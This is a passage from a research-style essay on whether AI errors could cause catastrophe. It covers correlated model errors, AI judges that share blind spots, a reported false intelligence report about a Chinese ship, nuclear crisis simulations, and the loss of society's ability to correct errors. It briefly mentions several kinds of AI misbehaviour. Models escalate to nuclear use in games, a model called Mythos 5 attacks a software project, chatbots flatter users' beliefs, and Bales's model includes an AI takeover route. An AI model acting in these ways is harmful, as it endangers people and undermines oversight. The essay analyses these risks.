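The 3/n rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

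### What correlation does to a group of systems

People often deal with an unreliable source by consulting several. Suppose *n* systems each estimate the same quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding more systems shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. With 100 systems, the results are:

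| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ² | 0.10σ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109σ² | 0.33σ | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.505σ² | 0.71σ | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.901σ² | 0.95σ | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a million systems would be worth no more than two independent ones.

Correlation makes errors happen together without raising their average number. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems that each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has a failure on a typical day, and its neighbours can help. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 100 hospitals have one at once on 1% of days, which could overwhelm a health service in a way that independent failures could not.

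### Evidence that models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on errors if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

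Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. With the models' rankings, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But someone whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than they would be if the firms ranked applicants independently.

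Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity after adjusting for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of the questions. If they agree on 80%, κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that κ between models from different developers rose with capability. They did not establish why, but harder questions explained little of the trend.

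Part of this agreement could arise because some wrong answers are especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. After this correction, pairs of models shared errors only modestly more than chance predicts, with average scores of roughly 0.09 to 0.17 out of a maximum of 1. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, so choosing dissimilar models may help. But the correction also discounts wrong answers that nearly every model tends to choose, and those are the errors most likely to cause widespread failure.

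How much combining models reduces errors seems to depend on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found less overlap in 500 calculation problems. Correlations between five models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so one model could correct some of another's errors.

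Shared sources can make models agree more, usually on the correct answer. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered radiology questions with and without first looking up evidence. Looking up evidence strengthened agreement on a correct answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11.

Copies of one model offer the least protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies forecasting together were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and were slightly less accurate as a group than one copy. Models from different companies may offer little more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three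 models were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models shared mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If three people gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads on every flip, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though none had made a mistake. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

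These studies tested models in experiments, not in real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence from deployed multi-agent systems limited. The third premise is therefore well supported for test questions, but researchers know much less about how often deployed systems fail together.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. But if 5% of errors are undetectable by any of the checks, at least 5% will get through, which is at least 50 times as many, and adding similar checks won't lower that minimum.

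Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another, which creates this kind of blind spot. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model to be correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy.

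Agreement between different models can still be a useful check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that such agreement could detect faulty reasoning better than models trained specifically to check each step. But on six problems, all four models on the panel agreed on an answer that the test marked wrong. Two of these answers were right but in an unexpected format. The other four were errors that no vote among these models could have exposed, because they came from a shared convention or assumption, such as giving energy per mole when the question called for it per gram.

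The fourth premise is therefore most plausible where one AI system checks another's work. A person who consults the original records, or a sensor that measures the quantity directly, can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than the AI being checked.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Few AI errors meet the fifth premise, because organisations can usually correct a record, repay money or repeat a test. One exception would be a dangerous organism that escaped and spread. Shah and colleagues give the example of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists have already warned of its dangers, but if they had not, an AI system doing research might have developed it without recognising those dangers.

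The premise also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a regional war or a worldwide disaster would not necessarily cause human extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a smaller scale of catastrophe, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Much less has to go wrong to cause that, so the argument from error is far more plausible for a catastrophe of that size than for extinction.

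### AI advice in a military crisis

War is one of the few settings where all five premises could hold at once. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

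The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report, which circulated through the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the error. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

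People had relied on AI for a serious decision, and it had made a serious error. Using AI a second time was not an independent check, because the report was built on the first answer. A human check worked, but only at the last moment. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts are under growing pressure to produce reports faster, which would leave less time for such checks.

Nobody can know whether boarding the ship would have led to war, since China might have limited its response to a protest. The account also rests on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN also could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

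AI did not cause every error in that war. In late February, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which still listed the site as a naval facility. Even a perfectly accurate model that relied on that database would have received false information.

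In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession.

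A model could escalate with an accurate view of the situation, so willingness to escalate is not in itself an epistemic failure. The models' predictions are more relevant. They were generally accurate in open-ended games, where GPT-5.2 was restrained and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time, and its opponents sometimes failed to foresee the change. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier, unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

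Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that the action was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models as advisers rather than as players. They gave eight models expert-written scenarios, repeated every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked twice could therefore get very different advice. Inconsistent answers are less likely to lead many advisers into the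 same error, but that offers little protection if an official asks only once.

Models used nuclear weapons much more readily in Payne's study than in the one by Jensen and colleagues. Every model that Jensen and colleagues tested recommended actually using them in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rates in Payne's games were two to three times as high. The repeated confrontations in those games may explain some of the difference, but the models and instructions also differed.

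Neither study can therefore predict what AI would advise in a real crisis. Neither compared the models with people on the same tasks, and developers have since surpassed the models used in both. Payne ran few games, and deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options that didn't include asking for more information, and their questions had no correct answers, so the results measure consistency, not accuracy.

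Jensen and colleagues also note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because humans made the decisions there too, based on a false report.

### The case that ordinary engineering is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm. They argue that mistakes involve no adversary who looks for the weakest point in a system's defences and tries again after a failure, so testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar.

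They add that where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop mistakes. Where mistakes are the main concern, as in industrial safety, people already take precautions. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them. For the dangers that remain, Shah and colleagues recommend three measures:

- *Avoiding extreme stakes.* Few settings exist in which a handful of actions could do severe harm without an adversary, so people could simply keep AI out of them.
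- *Shields.* A separate system verifies that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. Engineers used this method with an AI system that cooled data centres.
- *Staged deployment.* Developers start where little is at stake and fix problems before moving on, as they have done with self-driving cars.

Staged deployment can be very effective at finding rare faults before they cause many accidents. Suppose a system has a fault that causes one accident in every million uses. A trial of 10,000 uses has only a 1% chance of revealing it, but a second stage of a million uses has a 63% chance, and a third stage of 10 million would almost certainly reveal it. The developer could then fix the fault after one or a few accidents. Without the stages, the same fault would cause about 100 accidents a day once people used the system 100 million times a day.

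### Rare events, changed conditions and silent failures

This method works only if the first few accidents are tolerable. When a single failure could start a war or release a dangerous organism, developers cannot wait for one to happen and then fix the fault. They would have to show in advance that the failure is extremely rare, and under the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take an impractical number of tests.

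A trial may also miss a fault that appears only when conditions change. Carchidi describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put traffic signals out of action. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on, and the sudden, widespread failures seem to have overwhelmed the remote staff who help the cars. The staff could presumably have handled the same number of failures spread over several weeks. But the cars stopped instead of driving on, and Waymo suspended its service for the day, so the incident is also evidence that ordinary precautions can limit the harm from a shared failure.

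Other failures give no sign that anything has gone wrong. People notice when a car stops in the road, but a false intelligence report looks like a true one until somebody checks it. During a staged rollout, developers may count such errors as successes and then give the system more important work. Slowing the rollout would not help unless somebody also checked a sample of the system's answers against independent evidence.

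Correlated errors also weaken the comparison with human mistakes. Doctors in different hospitals make different errors and don't all change their habits overnight, whereas an update to a widely used model can change every copy at once. Safety practices designed for scattered human errors may therefore be less effective against AI errors, even if the AI makes fewer of them.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Shah and colleagues class harm that builds up from small errors over a long period as structural, so their claim doesn't cover it. They also accept that severe harm from mistakes is more plausible in research that could produce harmful technologies and in military applications, where competition may lead people to deploy AI despite the risks.

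For most uses of AI, their objection succeeds. Errors in customer service, office work and even most medicine are frequent enough to find, limited in their effects, or both. Testing cannot rule out a catastrophe because of rare events, changed conditions and silent failures, but these do not make one likely. The argument from error is strongest in the two areas that Shah and colleagues set apart, where they rely heavily on keeping AI away from extreme stakes. The incident with the Chinese ship suggests that this will be difficult, because an analyst's use of a chatbot to interpret some documents was enough for AI to affect a military crisis, without anyone deciding to give it control.

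Another commenter on the forum post suggests preparing for the failure of every other safeguard, as nuclear engineers do when they build a "core catcher", a floor shaped to divide up molten fuel that escapes from the reactor. The commenter had escaped AI systems in mind, but the idea also applies to errors. A military could require someone to confirm an alarming report from the original evidence, without AI, before anyone acts on it. In the case of the ship, officials didn't look closely enough to find the error until after the aircraft had taken off.

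## The argument that society could lose its ability to correct errors

The false report about the Chinese ship did no lasting harm because officials rechecked the intelligence and found the mistake. Independent checks and staged deployment depend on people like them, who can tell a true answer from a false one and still take the trouble to do it. Some researchers fear that AI will make such people rarer. Society would then notice errors more slowly, including errors that AI had not caused.

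Society-level epistemic risk is the risk that AI weakens people's shared capacity to form accurate beliefs and correct mistakes. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) include damage to people's ability to reason and to the information they all draw on. Even an accurate AI can cause such damage. Suppose a town's residents get their local news from a chatbot that correctly summarises the local paper. If they cancel their subscriptions and the paper closes, nobody will report on the council any more.

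The idea is older than today's chatbots. In a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote about "epistemic security", a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and assess reliable information. They worried about scarce attention, isolated communities and the difficulty of telling which sources deserve trust. They distinguished adversaries, who spread falsehoods on purpose, from "blunderers", who do so in good faith. Seger also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which names three mechanisms of decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops.

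Persuasion is the most familiar of these, and experiments have already found that chatbots can change political opinions. It can be deliberate or a side effect, as when a chatbot flatters its users' existing beliefs. It weakens correction if it convinces the people who would otherwise have objected. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes another obstacle to correction, an "epistemic flood" in which producing plausible content becomes much easier than verifying it. In January 2024, calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire shortly before a primary. Anyone can now make such a recording in minutes, but officials still have to trace the calls and reach the same voters with a correction before they vote.

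### Handing over the work of thinking

Cognitive offloading means giving mental work to a tool, such as a calculator or a shopping list. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) extend the idea to people who let an AI system form and maintain their opinions. Offloading usually improves the immediate result, but people may lose a skill they will need when the tool is wrong or absent.

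In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, a second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version designed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the group without a chatbot.

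Experts may lose skills as well. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Any loss of skill would matter because a hospital would rely on these doctors to notice if the AI missed something.

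People can also accept a wrong answer that they might have rejected on their own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Good advice made participants more accurate, while faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no AI. Consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are also less willing to abstain from answering, even when they are paid to be accurate and the advice is wrong. Users can therefore pick up the habit of guessing that developers would like to train out of models.

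None of this makes offloading harmful in itself. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that people have always used external aids to think, and that the danger is delegating without any structure that preserves learning. The Turkish experiment supports this, since two chatbots built on the same model had quite different effects on students' exam results. But those students were learning new material, and a structure that helps someone acquire a skill may not be enough to keep a busy expert practising one.

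### When outputs become inputs

A feedback loop arises when people learn from AI systems that have learned from people. *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a laboratory example. Participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether they looked sadder or happier on average. They answered "sadder" about 53% of the time, although the two were equally common. An AI system trained on their answers said "sadder" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's judgements then became more likely to say "sadder".

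An AI system can amplify a bias because guessing the more common answer reduces its errors. If 53% of the training answers are "sadder" and a picture gives no clue, the best guess is "sadder" every time. The clearer the evidence, the less a system gains by favouring the common answer. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so feedback between people and AI can reduce errors as well as amplify them. Their task was brief and trivial, so the results are weak evidence of how fast such a bias would spread among people who argue with one another and read different sources.

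*Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes a disease, "Bixonimania", that was apparently invented in preprints (papers posted before review) under the name of a researcher who did not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who had relied on AI-generated text. Each repetition gives later readers, human or machine, another apparent source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) predicts more such repetition as AI agents contribute heavily to the information they learn from.

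In 2024, many people expected that training AI models on AI-written text would ruin the models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues trained several generations of a small language model, each on text written by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. This degradation is called *model collapse*, and it begins with the loss of rare facts. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and the next model learns from 1,000 documents drawn at random, the chance that none contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later generation can recover it from the one before.

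Collapse on this scale depended on discarding the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing it, and performance no longer collapsed. In a simple mathematical version, error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces old. When the data accumulates, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. Developers who keep their human data can therefore avoid the worst of the collapse. The equivalent for a society is to keep its original records, and people who consult them, so that someone can trace "Bixonimania" to its source and find that the author never existed.

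### An adviser that is almost always right

If everyone consulted an adviser that answered any question and was right 99.99% of the time, people would be wrong far less often than they are now. But because the adviser was so good, nobody would check its answers, and each remaining error would be harder to find than the errors of a worse adviser.

Part of the difficulty is rarity. If the adviser's error rate is ε, someone who checks answers at random has to check about 1/ε of them to come across one error. The checker also has to recognise it. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the checker makes mistakes at a rate *c*, independently of the adviser. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability that it is the adviser is

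ε(1 − c) / (ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)c).

| Adviser's accuracy | Checks needed to meet one error | Chance that the adviser is wrong, if a 99.9% accurate checker disagrees | The same, if the checker is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 9% | 1% |

A good checker who disagrees with the 99% adviser has probably caught a mistake, but if the adviser is right 99.99% of the time, the mistake is probably the checker's and it is sensible to defer. If checkers always defer, however, the adviser's errors are never discovered. The last column also includes the effect of lost skill. A checker whose own error rate has risen from 0.1% to 1% would be right in only one dispute in a hundred.

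The table compares only opinions. A checker with the patient's record or a laboratory result has better evidence than an opinion, and can overrule the adviser however accurate it is on average. So the adviser's errors stay correctable as long as people keep independent evidence and know how to use it.

Better accuracy reduces the number of errors, and it can easily outweigh the loss of some checking. Suppose a society adopts *N* new answers a year, of which a fraction *ε* are wrong, and discovers a fraction *r* of its hidden errors each year. The number of hidden errors settles at about *Nε/r*. With a million answers a year, an adviser that is 99% accurate and a discovery rate of 50%, there would be 20,000 hidden errors. Raising accuracy to 99.99% would cut this to 200 if people kept checking as before, but if the discovery rate fell to 0.5%, the number would be back at 20,000. If nobody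 checked at all, 100 errors would still accumulate every year, without limit, at 99.99% accuracy.

Whether society loses its ability to correct errors depends on whether people's checking declines faster than the AI adviser's errors do, so knowing the adviser's accuracy is not enough to predict the outcome. Some errors become obvious, as when a badly designed bridge cracks, but a mistake about a drug's slow side effects might never do so. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, adds that relying on dependable answers can remove people's reason to understand the subject, and someone who doesn't understand it will miss even fairly obvious signs of error.

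### Why each person stops checking

Errors could go uncorrected even if nobody is lazy or foolish. Suppose checking an answer takes $1 of a person's time and acting on a wrong one costs $1,000. At 99% accuracy, the expected loss from not checking is $10, so checking is worthwhile. At 99.99%, the expected loss is 10 cents, so it isn't. But if a million people have received the same answer and it is wrong, one published check could save them $1 billion. With a one in 10,000 chance of error, that check has an expected value of $100,000 to society but only 10 cents to the person who makes it.

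*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model built around a similar gap. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make the effort to study a case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they get no reward for that contribution. When AI supplies advice about the particular case, people study less. Their decisions improve at first, but they add less to the shared knowledge.

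That stock also goes out of date. If X is its precision (the inverse of its variance, so a higher number means better knowledge), then

1/X_next = 1/(X + contributions) + drift.

Drift measures how much the world changes between one period and the next. Suppose X, the stock of general knowledge, is 4 and drift is 0.05. People have to contribute 1 in each period to keep X at 4, since 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If they contribute only 0.5, X falls to about 3.7 in the next period, and it would eventually settle at about 2.9 if contributions stayed at 0.5. But X may fall further, because people gain less from studying a case when they have less general knowledge to draw on, and so they contribute still less.

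Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the return to effort cuts effort by less than 4%, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but does not cause a collapse. If effort responds more strongly, a society that starts with too little knowledge will lose what it has, and once the AI is accurate enough, every society will. Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls, peaking at a lower accuracy than the level that makes collapse inevitable. They consider deliberately making the AI's advice less precise to keep people learning. Better sharing of what people know helps in every version of the model.

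This strengthens the thought experiment, because the harm comes from the AI being good at its job. But it is still theoretical and rests on strong assumptions. Knowledge of the particular case is worth nothing without general knowledge, and in the main version the AI contributes no general knowledge. The second assumption is weaker for an AI that makes discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI-generated data and find that the same forces operate unless it can fully replace human learning, although with such data some general knowledge survives even the collapse. As real-world evidence, they cite the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where activity fell as people took their questions to AI. This decline fits the model but is far less severe than a society losing its general knowledge.

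### Epistemia

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a harm they call *epistemia*, in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine gives its users several documents to weigh, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect epistemia to persist even when AI systems are accurate.

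The adviser in the thought experiment does harm only through its undiscovered errors, but Epistemia would be harmful even if every answer were true, because people would stop exercising judgement. Some people won't consider this a loss. Airline passengers don't evaluate their pilot's decisions, and few of them mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would presumably answer that the pilot has evaluated those decisions, whereas a language model only continues a text in a likely way, without evaluating anything.

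They overstate this part of their case when they write that language models have no means of monitoring their own uncertainty and must always produce an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the AA-Omniscience questions that it could not answer correctly, and GPT-4o could often identify its own false statements once researchers removed the pressure to lie. The definition of epistemia does not depend on this claim about how models work, since a user can accept a fluent answer without thought whatever produced it. People reasonably worry most about epistemia when no human has examined the claim that the user accepts, which is close to the problem of the unchecked adviser.

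### From decline to catastrophe

Societies have survived despite false beliefs for most of history, but two philosophers have tried to explain how being badly informed could lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have withstood. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) proposes a related account in which several harms make one another worse.

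| | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Decisive hypothesis | Developers build an extremely capable AI; its goals conflict with human survival; it gathers power or resources to pursue them; people fail to stop it |
| Accumulative hypothesis | AI causes many smaller disruptions; they spread through connected systems; they amplify one another and wear down resilience; past some threshold, a further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse |
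| Polycrisis | AI causes several distinct harms; together they do much more damage than they would separately; the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligent machine. Forged evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, so Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to study "social" and "existential" risks from AI separately.

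In Bales's model, most of the damage comes from harms that reduce society's capacity to respond to other harms. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Wealthy people may be too well protected to notice that anything is wrong. A degraded "epistemic environment", full of disinformation and distrust, can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. False beliefs do damage indirectly in this model, by leaving a society less able to deal with a cyberattack or an epidemic.

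Bales then describes three routes to a permanent disaster. Power could become concentrated in very few hands. Competition could push institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems, and nobody could then take those decisions back. An AI takeover that a healthy society would have prevented could succeed in a weakened one. A forum post, *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, describes a scenario in which nothing collapses, but people defer more and more to AI systems until the arrangement sustains itself. Any mistake built into those systems could then last indefinitely.

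The harm that interactions add depends on how much further harm each round causes. Suppose disinformation worsens unemployment, which makes people more receptive to disinformation, and each cycle adds a fraction *g* of the harm added by the one before. The total is then 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g) times the original harm. At g = 0.5 the loop doubles the harm, and at g = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If g reaches 1, the harm grows until something outside the loop stops it. Bales makes the same point without the formula and warns most about loops whose effect fades slowly or not at all. Nobody has measured *g* for any of the loops in these accounts.

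The accumulative hypothesis and the polycrisis need no single dramatic failure, which makes their early steps easier to believe than those of a takeover. AI already causes some of the harms they start from. The last step, from a troubled society to one that can never recover, is harder to justify. Bales calls the arguments for this step speculative and claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further work.

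### Governing AI without agreed facts

Epistemic decline could also cause the other catastrophes researchers fear, by disabling the institutions meant to prevent them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that if AI erodes public consensus and regulators' ability to enforce rules, society will be unable to coordinate against more advanced dangers, including misuse and loss of control. Yang and colleagues likewise think that humanity's handling of every other risk, from AI or not, may depend on how well its institutions keep working.

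It took logs, replays and trusted investigators to establish why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in 2026. If the developer's AI had written the only readable account of the logs, no official could check that account, and half the public thought the incident was staged, a government could hardly decide whether to restrict the model, tighten the tests or do nothing.

But a society can govern even when it disagrees about the facts. Governments restricted smoking while the tobacco industry was still disputing the evidence, though the dispute delayed them by years and many people died in the meantime. Disagreement usually makes regulation slower and weaker, which matters more for dangers that develop quickly, as loss of control might. A regulator with competent staff and its own access to the evidence can act while the public is still arguing, but public agreement would not help if the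 staff all relied on the same unchecked adviser.

### Whether the fears have outrun the evidence

People have predicted the collapse of shared truth before. Bales, who takes the danger seriously, concedes in a footnote that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Budak et al., 2024) reviewed research on social media and found that most people saw little false content, with exposure concentrated in a small group who already wanted to see it. Even a large increase in easily produced falsehoods would change little if few people saw them and fewer believed them.

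These findings mainly concern persuasion by false posts. They are less relevant to a trusted adviser that people consult on purpose and that is usually right. The evidence on offloading is more relevant, but it consists of results such as one mathematics exam and one medical procedure. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who leave their opinions to language models may lose some of their capacity to reason independently. This is reasonable, but so far it is only an extrapolation.

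The thresholds are less well supported. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a point beyond which society can no longer recover, but in a footnote Kasirzadeh leaves the location of such points to other research. Acemoglu and colleagues do derive a threshold, but it exists only if people's effort responds very strongly to incentives, and they do not estimate whether it does. Societies also repair themselves. The zigzags in Kasirzadeh's drawing of the path to collapse are recoveries, and the hypothesis needs an explanation for why they would stop.

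Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, replies with an analogy to financial crises. For years before such a crisis, banks can run down their reserves without visible harm, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. The system looks sound until reserves fall below a critical level, and then it fails all at once. One would therefore expect no measured damage in a society shortly before a collapse, just as in a healthy one. Small accidents may not prompt reform either, because the system absorbs them.

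The reply is fair, but if the same quiet period is expected whether the outcome is good or bad, it is no evidence for the hypothesis. Supporters of the hypothesis then need another way to test it. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks introduced after the financial crisis, in which they work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

### AI as a corrector of errors

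AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Afterward, about a quarter of the believers were no longer confident that the theory was true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

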